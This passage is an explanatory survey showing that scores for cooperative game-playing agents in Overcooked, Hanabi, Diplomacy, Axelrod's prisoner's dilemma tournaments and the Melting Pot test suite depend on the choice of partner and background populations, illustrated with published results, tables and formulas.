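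The advantage was smaller with people than with a simulated human, and Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because people learned to work around the agents' habits. The advantage also depended on which participants' games were included. Before the main analysis, the researchers removed 41 games, including some in which participants had mostly got in the agent's way to see what it would do. With all the data included, the lead over the self-play agent just missed statistical significance (p = .06).

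More recently, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) argue in *OvercookedV2* that most of these failures come from unfamiliar situations rather than clashing conventions. A partner who takes a slightly different route can put an agent in a position that never came up in training, and the agent then gets stuck. To test this, they trained ten agents per kitchen by ordinary self-play and ten more by self-play that started from positions collected in games between different agents. Agents from different runs never trained together, so they could not develop shared conventions.

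| Kitchen | Ordinary: self-play | Ordinary: cross-play | Varied starts: self-play | Varied starts: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Cross-play scores roughly doubled in two kitchens, so unfamiliar situations clearly account for much of the failure. The gap between self-play and cross-play almost disappeared in Forced Coordination, but it was still 71 points in Coordination Ring and 44 in Counter Circuit, so clashing conventions may explain part of the failure in those two. The distinction matters to anyone trying to fix an agent, because practice in more situations helps with unfamiliar situations but may do nothing about clashing conventions. It matters less for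 interpreting a score, which depends on the agent's partner in either case.

The size of the gap also varies between laboratories. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports results for ten agents trained by self-play with a version of the same learning algorithm. In Coordination Ring, they scored 287 in self-play and 41 in cross-play. Their self-play score was higher than that of Gessler and colleagues' ordinary agents, but their cross-play score was less than half as high.

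### Diplomacy without human data

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. Only one can win outright, but players need temporary allies, because an attack usually succeeds only if another unit supports exactly that move. In the "no-press" version, players cannot send messages, so they have to coordinate through their moves.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA by self-play, with no human games to learn from. In a two-player version, which is zero-sum, DORA beat top human players with an average score of 78% over 26 games. For the seven-player game, the researchers put one agent in a single seat and filled the other six with copies of another. The comparison agents DipNet and SearchBot had learned from human games. HumanDNVI-NPU had started from human games and then improved by self-play.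 An agent exactly as good as the rest would score one seventh, or 14.3%. The scores in percent were:

| Agent in the single seat | with six DipNet | with six SearchBot | with six HumanDNVI-NPU | with six DORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | 49.4 | – | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | 45.6 | 36.3 | – | 3.2 |
| DORA | 22.8 | 11.0 | 2.2 | – |

DORA scores below an equal share when it plays alone against six SearchBots, and SearchBot scores almost nothing when it plays alone against six DORAs. An evaluator could cite either result as evidence that the lone agent is weak. The ranking of the two agents can also reverse when a different agent fills the other seats. SearchBot scores more than twice as much as DORA when that agent is DipNet, but DORA scores about four times as much as SearchBot when it is HumanDNVI-NPU.

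Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that each group of agents had settled on its own way of playing, and that outsiders playing among them cannot compete. A second training run of DORA with the same method supports this. A single agent from one run, playing with six from the other, scored 7.5% or 3.2%, depending on which run it came from. Some of the same researchers later returned to using human play in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), where only DORA starts from scratch and the other agents start from networks that imitate recorded human games.

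### Whether better training removes the dependence

A developer might reply that these are failures of training, and that the score of an agent that has learned to work with strangers no longer depends much on who they are. There is good evidence that training can help. Other-Play raised the cross-play score in Hanabi from 2.52 to 15.32. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), an agent trained with partners that followed different conventions scored higher with 25 people in Coordination Ring than an expert human partner had. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies the kitchens as well as the partners, and its agents beat earlier methods in cross-play, with simulated humans, and with people.

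But these are all gains over particular populations of partners. The lever game shows how much that can matter, even for a method with a proof behind it. Hu and colleagues prove that Other-Play is the best rule for everyone to adopt, provided that the levers carry no labels that both players understand. The proof says nothing about partners who have adopted something else:

| Focal agent | with a copy | with an agent from another self-play run | with an agent from another Other-Play run |
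|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play agent | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Other-Play agent | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |

In a population of strangers made up of Other-Play agents and ordinary self-play agents, an Other-Play agent scores higher than a self-play agent only if more than about 11% of the strangers also use Other-Play.

Training with varied partners has a similar limit, because someone has to decide how the partners will vary. A method called FCP builds a collection of partners and then trains an agent to work with all of them. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an FCP agent in a kitchen that offers both onions and tomatoes. Its training partners had different habits, but all aimed for the highest-scoring soup, which uses onions. When paired with a person who preferred tomatoes, the agent kept adding onions and ruined the person's soup.

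*PopGen* (2026) finds the same kind of rigidity with scripted partners. When the partner filled the pot and started the cooking, a self-play agent served 5.55 soups per game and an FCP agent served 2.96. Neither agent served any when the partner filled the pot but never started the cooking, and the self-play agent fetched plates 22 times per game for soup that was not cooking. The agent that *PopGen* proposes did better with both partners, but it also dropped from 8.14 soups with the first partner to 0.72 with the second.

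*Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Hammond, Craggs and colleagues, 2024) measures an agent's robustness as its average score over a set of partners it has not met, and uses a subscript to show that the measure depends on that set. The paper's training method improved Hanabi scores by up to 17% with new partners drawn from the same population as the training partners. It also improved scores with agents trained by Other-Play, which is a separate result because those agents form a different set.

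## Ad hoc teamwork and the choice of test partners

An evaluator who tests how well an agent works with unfamiliar partners has to choose those partners. Researchers who study ad hoc teamwork include this choice in their definition of the problem.

*Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) posed ad hoc teamwork as a challenge to the field. Its opening example is a bicycle accident in a foreign park, where several bystanders rush to help but have never met, may not share a language, and do not know who has a phone or first-aid training. Rescue robots from different countries could be in the same position at an earthquake site, as could a new software agent that has to work with old ones nobody can change any more.

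### The procedure of 2010

Stone and colleagues propose a procedure for comparing two agents. Its inputs are a set A of possible teammates, a set D of tasks, and a minimum expected score for a competent team.

1. Draw a task from D.
2. Draw a team of two or more agents from A that can be expected to reach the minimum score.
3. Remove one member of the team at random.
4. Put the first agent in the empty place, run the task, and add the team's score to that agent's total.
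5. Do the same for the second agent, with the same task and the same teammates.
6. Repeat all of this many times and compare the totals.

The agent with the higher total is the better ad hoc team player "in domain D over the set of possible teammates A". An ad hoc score is therefore defined relative to a set of teammates. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) also lists the teammates among the inputs of the problem, along with the task and the description of the environment.

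The set of possible teammates can be very broad. It may even be infinite, defined only by limits such as a maximum speed of two metres per second. The tested agents may know the set, but not which of its members they will meet in a given trial.

The minimum score also affects how often each teammate appears. Suppose A contains six drivers that keep left and three that keep right, and the task is for two drivers to pass each other. Mixed pairs crash, so step 2 accepts only the 15 pairs of left-keepers and the 3 pairs of right-keepers. If each accepted pair is equally likely, the newcomer meets a left-keeper in 83% of trials, although left-keepers make up only 67% of A.

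Later work often uses the simpler measure of robustness, agent i's average score over a set E of partners it has not met:

R(i;E) = (1/|E|) · Σⱼ∈E M(i,j),

where |E| is the number of partners in the set. This is the population score S(i;q) with equal weight on each member of E and none on anybody else. Rahman, Cui and Stone (2023), in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*, use this measure. In Hanabi, Hammond and colleagues also average over the seats the agent can take and over relabellings of the colours. The relabelling makes the estimate less noisy, because each partner stands in for many. It also gives every colour version of a convention the same weight, whereas real players may favour some versions.

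### Watching ten games first

Bard and colleagues proposed a protocol for Hanabi that gives the agent some information about its teammates before it joins them. The evaluator keeps a pool of agents hidden from the developer. Each trial then has three steps:

1. The agent observes ten games that a team from the pool plays with copies of itself.
2. The agent takes the place of one player, chosen at random, for a single game.
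3. The evaluator resets the agent, so that it remembers nothing in the next trial.

Bard and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per team, with at least 100 different sets of observed games. They also ask evaluators to report each team's score without the newcomer, as a baseline, and the scores when teams in the pool are paired with each other. If all those pairings scored well, the teams would probably all be using the same convention.

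In games with three to five players, copies of a single pool agent fill all the other seats. If the teammates were different agents, a team might fail because two of them misunderstood each other, through no fault of the tested agent. Using copies makes failures easier to interpret, but the tested agent never has to join a team whose members disagree.

### Published and secret pools

Stone and colleagues assume that the developer knows the set of teammates, while Bard and colleagues keep it secret. Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020) argue in *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi* that both choices have drawbacks. With a published pool, anyone can repeat the test and compare a new agent with earlier ones, but a high score may only show that the developer specialised the agent to that pool. A secret pool makes such specialisation harder, but the test is difficult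 to reproduce, and it is unclear how to compare later agents with the original entrants once the pool becomes public. A good result may also reflect a developer's lucky guess about the secret pool.

In a 2018 Hanabi competition, the organisers kept the exact partner agents secret until the event. The winning agent averaged 20.57 points with copies of itself and 13.28 with the organisers' partners. The runner-up, built by members of Canaan's team, averaged 17.52 and 12.85. The winner's lead shrank from about three points with copies to less than half a point with the organisers' partners.

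Canaan and colleagues propose a compromise, in which the evaluator publishes a recipe for generating partners and produces a fresh pool for each test. Their recipe uses MAP-Elites, a search method that looks for the best agent of each kind instead of a single best agent. They describe an agent's kind by two measurements:

- Communicativeness is the share of turns on which the agent gives a hint when it could give one.
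- Information per play is how much the agent knows, on average, about the colour and rank of the cards it plays.

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and dividing each into 20 intervals gives a grid of 400 cells. Each agent is an ordered list of 15 rules taken from a set of 135, and it follows the first rule that applies. The program starts with random lists and later mixes and alters the best ones it has found. Each new agent plays 100 games with a copy of itself. The program then measures where the agent falls on the grid and keeps it if it scores higher than the agent already in that cell.

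Each of three runs, with a million candidates per run, filled 310 or 311 cells. In the situations that the researchers compared, which had 13 legal actions on average, agents from the same cell in different runs chose the same action 62% of the time. A new run therefore produces a similar but not identical pool.

"Diverse" here means spread out over the two chosen measurements. These capture how often an agent gives hints but not what the hints mean, so two agents whose colour codes contradict each other could fall in the same cell. All the agents also come from the same set of rules. If the evaluator draws partners uniformly from the filled cells, a reckless way of playing gets as much weight as a sensible one, even if few real players play recklessly.

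The researchers then tested how much an agent could gain in such a pool by adapting. An agent that always followed the best all-round strategy averaged 12.25 points with the pool it came from. An agent that was told each partner's cell and used the strategy that had worked best in that cell averaged 12.99. A fixed strategy therefore gets about 94% of what this kind of adaptation could achieve in this pool, so a high average there is weak evidence that an agent can adapt.

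A third agent had to infer the partner's cell during play, and averaged only 10.37. Its estimates of information per play were off by 0.27 on average, which is more than five cells. Canaan and colleagues suspect that the partners behaved differently with this agent than with copies of themselves, since what a player knows about its cards depends on the hints it receives. The same problem could affect the Hanabi protocol, because the ten observed games show only how the teammates play with each other.

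### A specialist and an adaptable agent

Consider a hypothetical pool in which each partner uses convention A or B. A specialist scores 24 with A partners and 5 with B partners, while an adaptable agent scores 17 with both. If p is the share of partners that use A, the specialist averages 24p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 19p, so it outscores the adaptable agent when p exceeds 12/19, or about 63%.

| Share of partners using A | Specialist | Adaptable agent | Ranked first |
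|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14.5 | 17 | Adaptable agent |
| 63.2% (12/19) | 17 | 17 | Tie |
| 80% | 20.2 | 17 | Specialist |

Both rankings are valid. Someone whose partners nearly all use A should choose the specialist. But a reader who sees only the specialist's score of 20.2 in an "ad hoc teamwork" test may conclude that it works well with unfamiliar partners, even though it fails with one partner in five.

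In the word game Codenames, one player gives a one-word clue and a teammate guesses which words on the board it refers to, so the two need similar ideas of which words belong together. Archibald and Brosnahan (2024) report in *Adapting to Teammates in a Cooperative Language Game* that agents built on a single language model often do well with some teammates and badly with others. Their agent contains several such models and gradually favours those that have worked with the current teammate. It often did nearly as well as the best of its models for that teammate, but it can only choose among the models it contains.

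### Choosing partners by the response they require

Evaluators can make the pool less arbitrary by considering what each partner requires of the tested agent. The best response to a partner is the policy that scores highest with it. If two partners behave differently but have the same best response, testing with both adds little.

Rahman and colleagues define a coverage set as a set of policies that includes at least one best response to every possible partner. It is a minimum coverage set if removing any policy would leave some partner without a best response. In one of their games, two agents score when they reach the same corner of a grid at the same time. The minimum coverage set has four policies, one for each corner, so four partners are enough to make every policy in the set necessary. The researchers use this idea to choose training partners, but it also applies to test partners.

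Their method also finds conventions that earlier methods missed because those methods looked for partners that do badly with each other's best responses. In a second version of the corner game, meeting at the same corner earns 8 or 10 points, but some pairs of different corners still earn 6. This makes the conventions partly compatible, and only the new method found all four.

Finding the full set is usually impossible because there are infinitely many possible partners, so the researchers decide in advance how many policies to look for. In a foraging task with six possible orders for collecting the objects, their method found five of the six in three runs and four in another. For the final tests, they wrote the partners by hand, six for the simplest game and fifteen for each corner game.

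*ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to evaluation. Wang and colleagues assume that a reward function can express what a future partner will want. To make a partner for Overcooked, they add rewards or penalties for particular events to the normal score, then train an agent on this modified score, along with a best response to that agent. They record how often each event occurs when the best response plays, and choose partners whose best responses have very different records. For two records scaled to length 1, their diversity measure is 1 − c², where c is the records' dot product. It is 0 if the best responses behave identically and 1 if they have no events in common. They also add earlier, less skilled versions of the chosen partners.

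*CooT* (2025) also uses this approach to pick ten partners for most of its kitchens. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library, supplies test partners based on reinforcement learning, hand-written rules and records of human play. For each partner, it reports an estimate of the highest score any agent can reach, so users can distinguish partners that are difficult to work with from those with which no agent can score well.

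These methods help an evaluator choose test partners without filling the pool with near-duplicates, but they do not measure how often the agent will meet each kind of partner in use. In the invented example, a pool with one partner for each convention gives A a 50% share, and the adaptable agent ranks first. If A has two variants with slightly different best responses, a minimum coverage set needs three partners, two of them from A. If the specialist scores 24 with either variant, it now averages 17.7 and ranks first, although A is no more common among real partners than before.

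Wang and colleagues also replace the raw score with a comparison to the best response, so that weak partners do not lower everyone's average. This also changes the share of A at which the ranking reverses. If the best possible score is 24 with A but only 18 with B, the specialist achieves 100% of the best score with A and 28% with B, while the adaptable agent achieves 71% and 94%. The specialist now ranks first only if A makes up more than 16/23 of the pool, or about 70%.

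### Trials with people

An evaluator can recruit human partners to test an agent that will work with people. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) recommends using simulated partners while a system is changing quickly and saving trials with real participants, which are slower and more expensive, for systems close to release.

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) uses both kinds of partner. It proposes an Overcooked agent that sorts its partner into one of several types and updates its guess as they play. The researchers recruited 119 people online, and each played three four-minute rounds in one of three kitchens, with a different agent each time. The new agent scored significantly higher than both comparison agents, and people rated it above the simpler one for trust and for how smoothly the team worked.

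The analysis included fewer than 119 people because the researchers removed games with inactive participants and questionnaires with wrong answers to check questions. The published test statistics imply about 86 people for the scores and 64 for the ratings, if everyone counted had complete data. The researchers also slowed the agents to human speed, since people take three or four actions in the time the game allows for ten. The result therefore applies to slowed agents and to people with four minutes' experience of them. People who work with an agent for months may learn its habits or lose patience with it.

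The same study tested the agents with twelve artificial partners that had behaviour preferences like those in *ZSC-Eval*. One comparison agent had simply learned to do well with its training partners on average. Its result in the ring-shaped kitchen depended heavily on who those partners were:

| Training partners | New agent | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play agents of varying skill | 596 | 289 |
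| Self-play agents trained to vary their behaviour | 568 | 336 |
| Agents with behaviour preferences, like the test partners | 648 | 640 |

The new agent leads by 308 points in the first row and 7 in the last. In this kitchen, an evaluator who had trained both agents with partners like those in the test would have seen almost no benefit from adapting. In the other kitchens, the comparison agent gained much less from training with such partners. In Forced Coordination, the comparison agent scored higher than the new agent whichever partners they had trained with, although the margins are uncertain.

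### Partners that learn or compete

Most of the artificial partners in these tests have fixed policies, so they may react to the agent but do not learn from one game to the next. Stone and colleagues note that the problem becomes much harder if the teammate also adapts, and a small example shows that such adaptation can reverse a ranking.

Hammond and colleagues use a version of the lever game with two rounds and ten levers worth 1 point each. Before the second round, each player sees which lever the other chose first. Suppose that everyone starts at random. One agent copies its partner's first choice, and another keeps its own. Their average scores are:

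| Focal agent | with a partner that keeps its lever | with a partner that copies |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Keeps its lever | 0.2 | 1.1 |

If the partner keeps its lever, copying it guarantees a match in the second round. But two copiers that start on different levers swap them and fail to match again. The copier would rank first in an evaluation that used only partners with fixed choices and last in one that used mostly copiers.

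More basically, ad hoc teamwork leaves out partners whose interests oppose the agent's. The bystanders in the park all want to help the cyclist, and Stone and colleagues describe such goals as perfectly aligned. Mirsky and colleagues allow teammates some aims of their own, such as a footballer's bonus for scoring goals, as long as these do not conflict with the common task. Wang and colleagues keep the normal game score in every partner's reward to prevent sabotage. A high ad hoc teamwork score therefore does not measure how an agent treats a partner that would gain by exploiting it.

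Rahman and colleagues suggest extending coverage sets to games with conflicting interests, but choosing partners by best response can then leave out partners that draw different behaviour from the agent being tested. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, always defecting is the best response both to a partner that always cooperates and to one that always defects. A minimum coverage set needs only one policy for both partners, so an evaluator might drop either as redundant. Yet tit for tat cooperates in every round with the partner that always cooperates and in only one round with the partner that always defects. Scoring agents by how close they come to the best response would also penalise cooperation. With a partner that always cooperates, always defect earns 50 points and would score 100%, while tit for tat earns 30 points and would score 60%.

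## Background populations in tournaments and test suites

Unlike tests of ad hoc teamwork, tournaments and test suites for mixed-motive games include counterparts that gain by exploiting the focal agent. The results depend on how many of these counterparts there are and how they play.

### Axelrod's first tournament

In 1979 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers who had studied the prisoner's dilemma to submit programs to play it. He received 14 and added one that moved at random. Each program played 200 rounds with every other program and with a copy of itself, and Axelrod ranked them by total points, so the programs served as one another's background population. Tit for tat, the simplest entry, won with an average of 504.5 points per match. Two players who always cooperated would have scored 600 each.

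Many researchers took this as evidence that tit for tat is a good strategy in general. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, dispute that and reprint the score of every pairing, so readers can check how much the win owed to particular counterparts. The runner-up, a program by Tideman and Chieruzzi, did better than tit for tat with the random program (573 points against 441) but much worse with a program by Graaskamp (310 against 597). Taking Graaskamp's program out of the field puts the runner-up first:

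| Program | Average with all 15 programs | Average without Graaskamp's program |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 504.5 | 497.9 |
| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 500.5 | 514.1 |
| Nydegger | 485.9 | 489.6 |

Axelrod called Graaskamp's program and one by Downing, which finished ninth and tenth, "kingmakers" because they largely determined the order of the eight programs above them.

Rapoport and colleagues also split the 15 programs into three groups of five, sent the winner of each group to a final, and repeated this for all 756,756 possible divisions. Tit for tat reached the final in 42.1% of the tournaments, more often than any other program, but won only 11.0% of all tournaments. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30.0%, and one by Stein and Rapoport won 24.8%.

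The score table suggests why. Both of those programs score 600 points against tit for tat, which scores 595. These are exactly the totals a program would produce by cooperating for 198 rounds and defecting in the last two. A five-point difference is small when scores range from about 100 to 700, but it can decide the winner among programs that cooperate with one another almost throughout, and the finalists were nearly always programs of this kind.

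The two-stage format uses the same programs and scores as Axelrod's and changes only which pairings count. It is not more correct than Axelrod's format, and Rapoport and colleagues claim only that it is equally reasonable.

Nobody can rerun the first tournament exactly, because the original code is lost. The blog Un peu de math reports a rerun with reimplemented programs in which tit for tat finished eighth. This ranking could reflect differences between the new programs and the originals, so it is weak evidence about what would have happened in 1979.

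### The second tournament

Axelrod then published his analysis and held a second tournament with 63 programs, which tit for tat also won. The second win was not an independent confirmation, because the first result had helped to shape the second population. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) report in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* that many of the new entrants knew how well tit for tat had done and designed their programs to resemble it or to cooperate with programs like it.

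Most of the code for this tournament survives. Knight and colleagues got the original programs running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Some programs make random moves, so the results vary even when the same programs compete. Tit for tat won 63% of the repetitions and a program by Otto Borufsen won 31%. The program that had originally finished second dropped to twelfth, possibly because of a bug or a lost change to its code.

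Programs in the field cooperated on 75% of moves on average, and the field was less varied than its size suggests. Axelrod had found that a program's scores with just five of the others predicted its average over the whole field, explaining 98% of the variation. Knight and colleagues got 96% with the same five. Replacing those five could therefore have changed the ranking much more than replacing five others.

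The researchers next added newcomers from a modern software library, which holds 209 strategies that were not in the original field. They tried every group of one to four newcomers, almost 79 million fields in all. Tit for tat won in 85% of the fields with one newcomer, 72% with two, 61% with three and 75% with four. Its win was therefore fairly robust to small additions, but even four newcomers make up only 6% of a field of 67.

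When all 209 newcomers were included, tit for tat fell out of the top 16. Borufsen's program ranked highest among the originals, in sixteenth place. Researchers had produced most of the leading strategies by automated training, and these strategies did well partly by exploiting weaker counterparts.

Tit for tat also lost its lead in the original field when Knight and colleagues gave every move a 1% chance of being flipped. A single accidental defection can set off a long series of retaliations between two tit for tat players. The researchers concede that this test is a little unfair because the entrants would probably have prepared for errors if the rules had mentioned them.

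### Winners across thousands of fields

Winning in many fields would be better evidence of a strategy's general skill than winning a single tournament. Glynatsi and Knight (2020), in *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*, looked for strategies that did so in more than 45,000 tournaments. For each trial, they drew a random field of between 3 and 195 strategies from a library of 195. The field then played four tournaments: a standard one, one in which any move might be flipped, one in which any round might be the last, and one with both. Glynatsi and Knight recorded each strategy's rank on a scale from 0 (first) to 1 (last).

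In standard tournaments, the best strategy had a median rank of 0.007, and all of the top fifteen had medians below 0.08. These strategies did well against almost any set of opponents the researchers drew. Tit for tat's median was 0.34, about a third of the way down the table, and it did better in standard tournaments than in any other type.

This is evidence that some strategies can stay near the top while the population changes. But ten of the top fifteen had been trained to do well against the strategies in this library, and every random field was drawn from it, so their success shows little about how they would do with new kinds of counterparts.

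None of the top fifteen strategies in standard tournaments was among the top fifteen in any other type of tournament. In tournaments where each round might be the last, the strategy that always defects came second, with a median of 0.014. Many of those games were very short, which left little time to punish a defector. With a 50% chance of ending after each round, for example, a game lasts two rounds on average. When the chance of ending was below 10%, defecting strategies no longer filled the top places.

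Glynatsi and Knight also asked what the successful strategies had in common. The best predictor of success was how a strategy's cooperation rate compared with the rest of its field. In standard tournaments, strategies did best when they cooperated about as often as the average or median strategy. When games could end at any moment, they did best when they cooperated about a tenth as often as the median one. A strategy's best cooperation rate therefore depends on the field it plays in.

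Entrants can also change the population on purpose. An anniversary tournament in 2004 allowed several entries per team, and a team from the University of Southampton submitted 60. Glynatsi and Knight recount that these programs recognised one another and colluded to raise the score of one of them. Three of the team's programs took the top places, with an advantage that none would have had as the team's only entry.

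### Melting Pot

In *Melting Pot*, the test suite by Leibo and colleagues, the evaluator, not the entrants, chooses the counterparts. The evaluator trains a background population in advance and reserves it for testing, so developers cannot train their agents with it. A substrate is the environment, including its map, objects and rules of physics, and a scenario is a substrate combined with a background population. The first version had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios, and added games in which players have different roles.

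Leibo and colleagues score a scenario by the average return of the focal players, where a player's return is the total reward it collects. If m of the N players are focal, the score is

F = (1/m) · Σᵢ E[Rᵢ],

where the sum runs over the focal players only, Rᵢ is the return of player i, and E denotes the average over chance events and over which agents fill the seats. The background players' returns do not enter the sum, but their behaviour affects every term in it.

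Fixing the background population turns the N-player game into a game for m players. Let s be the current state, including anything the background players remember, let a be the focal players' actions and b the background players' actions. The chance of moving to a new state s′ is then

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b P(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b).

The background players' choices have become part of the rules, like the weather in a sailing race.

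With one focal agent and a fixed counterpart, the repeated prisoner's dilemma is a one-player puzzle. If the counterpart plays tit for tat, an agent that cooperated in the previous round now gets 3 points for cooperating and 5 for defecting, while an agent that defected gets 0 and 1 respectively. Over ten rounds, the best strategy is to cooperate nine times and then defect, for 32 points. If the counterpart always defects, the agent does best by defecting every time, for 10 points. Each puzzle is a fixed task with a definite best answer, but the evaluator's choice of counterpart determines which task the agent faces.

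### Resident and visitor modes

A scenario is in resident mode when focal players outnumber background players, and in visitor mode when focal players are the minority. Resident scenarios usually test whether a group keeps cooperating when a few strangers join it. Visitor scenarios often test whether an agent can pick up the customs of an existing group.

The proportion of focal players can reverse a ranking even if the background agents all behave in the same way. Suppose eight players each play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with each of the other seven, and every background player always defects. With the payoffs used earlier, the average focal return per match is:

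| Focal strategy | Resident mode (seven focal, one background) | Visitor mode (one focal, seven background) |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 25.7 | 0 |
| Always defect | 10 | 10 |
| Tit for tat | 27 | 9 |

Tit for tat ranks first as a resident because six of its seven matches are with copies of itself. As a visitor, it meets only defectors and drops to second place, behind always defect. A resident score is therefore close to a self-play score, while a visitor score mainly measures how the agent does with the evaluator's agents.

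Leibo and colleagues add a "universalization" test, in which one policy fills every seat. In a substrate where players keep chemical reactions going, a learning method called OPRE did well in training and in the other scenarios but poorly on this test. The agents had each specialized in part of the work during training, so a group of identical copies left the other parts undone.

### Training for the group's reward

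Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three learning methods. They also trained a "prosocial" version of each, in which all the players shared their rewards, so each agent learned to raise the group's average reward. One might expect these agents to do best in games that call for cooperation.

On average, the prosocial versions did worse than the selfish ones. In two coordination games, Stag Hunt and Bach or Stravinsky, the prosocial versions of two of the methods scored about as well as the selfish ones in self-play but scored closer to random play in the test scenarios. They had trained only with cooperative partners and had never needed to protect themselves, so defectors could exploit them.

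The results were different in Clean Up, where players earn reward by picking berries, but someone has to clean a river or the berries stop growing. Only prosocial training produced agents that did significantly better than random play in this game. Sharing rewards can also make learning harder, because an agent that does nothing still gets credit for what others achieve. Some of the poor scores may therefore come from weak skills rather than from trusting the wrong counterparts.

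Prosocial training usually led to a worse main score, but it raised the background players' average return except in the chemistry and cooking substrates, where the prosocial agents had not learned to do their share.

### Focal, background and total return

Agapiou and colleagues wanted one main measure that applies across the whole suite and makes it easy to compare learning methods. They explain that the total return of all players, which one might expect a suite for measuring cooperation to use, would not work because it is always zero in a zero-sum game.

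The choice between focal return and total return matters in mixed-motive games. Against a counterpart that always cooperates, always defect has a higher focal return than tit for tat, as the earlier score table shows. But tit for tat has the higher total return, 60 points to 50, because its counterpart earns as much as it does, while always defect's counterpart earns nothing.

Both versions of the suite therefore propose secondary measures for anyone considering a practical use. One is the background players' average return, which can show whether the focal agents do well at other players' expense. Another is how evenly those returns are spread. Agapiou and colleagues suggest that effects on the background population may indicate how the focal agents would affect people. That depends on how closely the background agents resemble people.

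### The 2023 contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a public competition in which only focal return counted. It used four mixed-motive substrates. Teams could practise on 22 public scenarios, and the organisers kept another 51 hidden for the final ranking of 23 teams. They scaled the scores so that 1 matched the best of the earlier agents, and eight teams scored above 1.

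The hidden scenarios used new background agents that were similar in kind to the public ones. In the prisoner's dilemma substrate, for example, the public scenarios included unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors, and "grim" players that cooperate until someone defects against them once or twice, then always defect. Teams also received scores on 12 of the 51 hidden scenarios during a ten-day practice phase and could adjust their agents before choosing their final entries. The organisers suspect that the final scenarios resembled the public ones more closely than they had intended.

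The winning entry was a set of hand-written rules for each substrate. In Territory, where players claim walls by painting them, its agents began with a fixed sequence of turns and shots. A neighbour that did not do the same had to be a background player, and the rules directed the agents to hunt it. Videos of the contest show two focal agents eliminating the only background player and then sharing the territory. The Southampton programs had also recognised their own side.

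Trivedi and colleagues found that teams with high focal returns often left the background players with low ones, especially when the teams' agents followed hand-written rules. They had defined cooperative intelligence as an agent's ability to reach its goals "in ways that also promote social welfare" and had picked scenarios in which an agent could do both, but the ranking did not require agents to do both. In hindsight, they recommend using several measures of welfare. They also recommend a separate ranking for each substrate, because the top two teams excelled in some substrates and failed badly in others.

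The organisers announced a successor contest for agents based on language models. They planned to build it on Concordia, a software library for simulating groups of such agents, and to apply the lessons from Melting Pot to its design. Using language models as counterparts makes scenarios harder to keep constant, because a scenario changes if the company behind a background model updates that model, even when the instructions stay the same.

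### Profiles of prosocial ability

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, reanalysed the contest to find out which cooperative abilities contributed to the scores. For each of the 51 scenarios, the organisers had marked 16 possible demands as present or absent. Tešić and colleagues kept seven: coping with newcomers, being a visitor, time pressure, following conventions, teaching, forgiveness and reciprocity.

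For each contest entry, their model estimates a number θ between 0 and 1 for every demand, which stands for the entry's ability to meet it. It also estimates a base chance ρ, which applies whenever a demand is absent. The predicted score in a scenario, itself on a scale from 0 to 1, is the product of seven factors:

predicted score = Πⱼ [(1 − δⱼ) · ρ + δⱼ · θⱼ],

where δⱼ is 1 if demand j is present and 0 if it is absent. Multiplying means that a strong ability cannot fully make up for a weak one.

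Two entries show how this works. One by Team 1 has a base chance of 0.84, a visitor ability of 0.97 and a reciprocity ability of 0.42. One by Team 4 has 0.81, 0.51 and 0.82. Inserting the published estimates into the formula gives these predictions:

| Demand present in the scenario | Team 1's entry | Team 4's entry |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Being a visitor | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Reciprocity | 0.14 | 0.23 |

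Team 1's entry ranks first when most of the scenarios are visits, and Team 4's ranks first when most involve reciprocity. Some low-scoring entries in the contest had higher estimates for reciprocity and following conventions than some high-scoring ones.

The higher-scoring entries also had higher base chances, so they did well in scenarios with none of the seven demands. Tešić and colleagues suggest that some teams may have specialised in scenarios where cooperation brought no advantage. General competence at the games would produce the same pattern, and the scores alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

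### How far the profiles carry over

To test their model, Tešić and colleagues averaged each entry's scores over blocks of five episodes, fitted the model to 80% of the blocks, and predicted the rest. The model did better than predicting the entry's mean score for most entries but did poorly for several, and the researchers interpret only the profiles that explained more than 25% of the variation.

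Results from an earlier model in the contest report, which also took the substrates into account, show roughly how large the improvement is. Across eight entries, the average squared error was 0.055 when predicting from the mean, 0.026 with the profile model, and 0.013 with XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method that does not produce a profile. The labels contain useful information that the profile model only partly uses.

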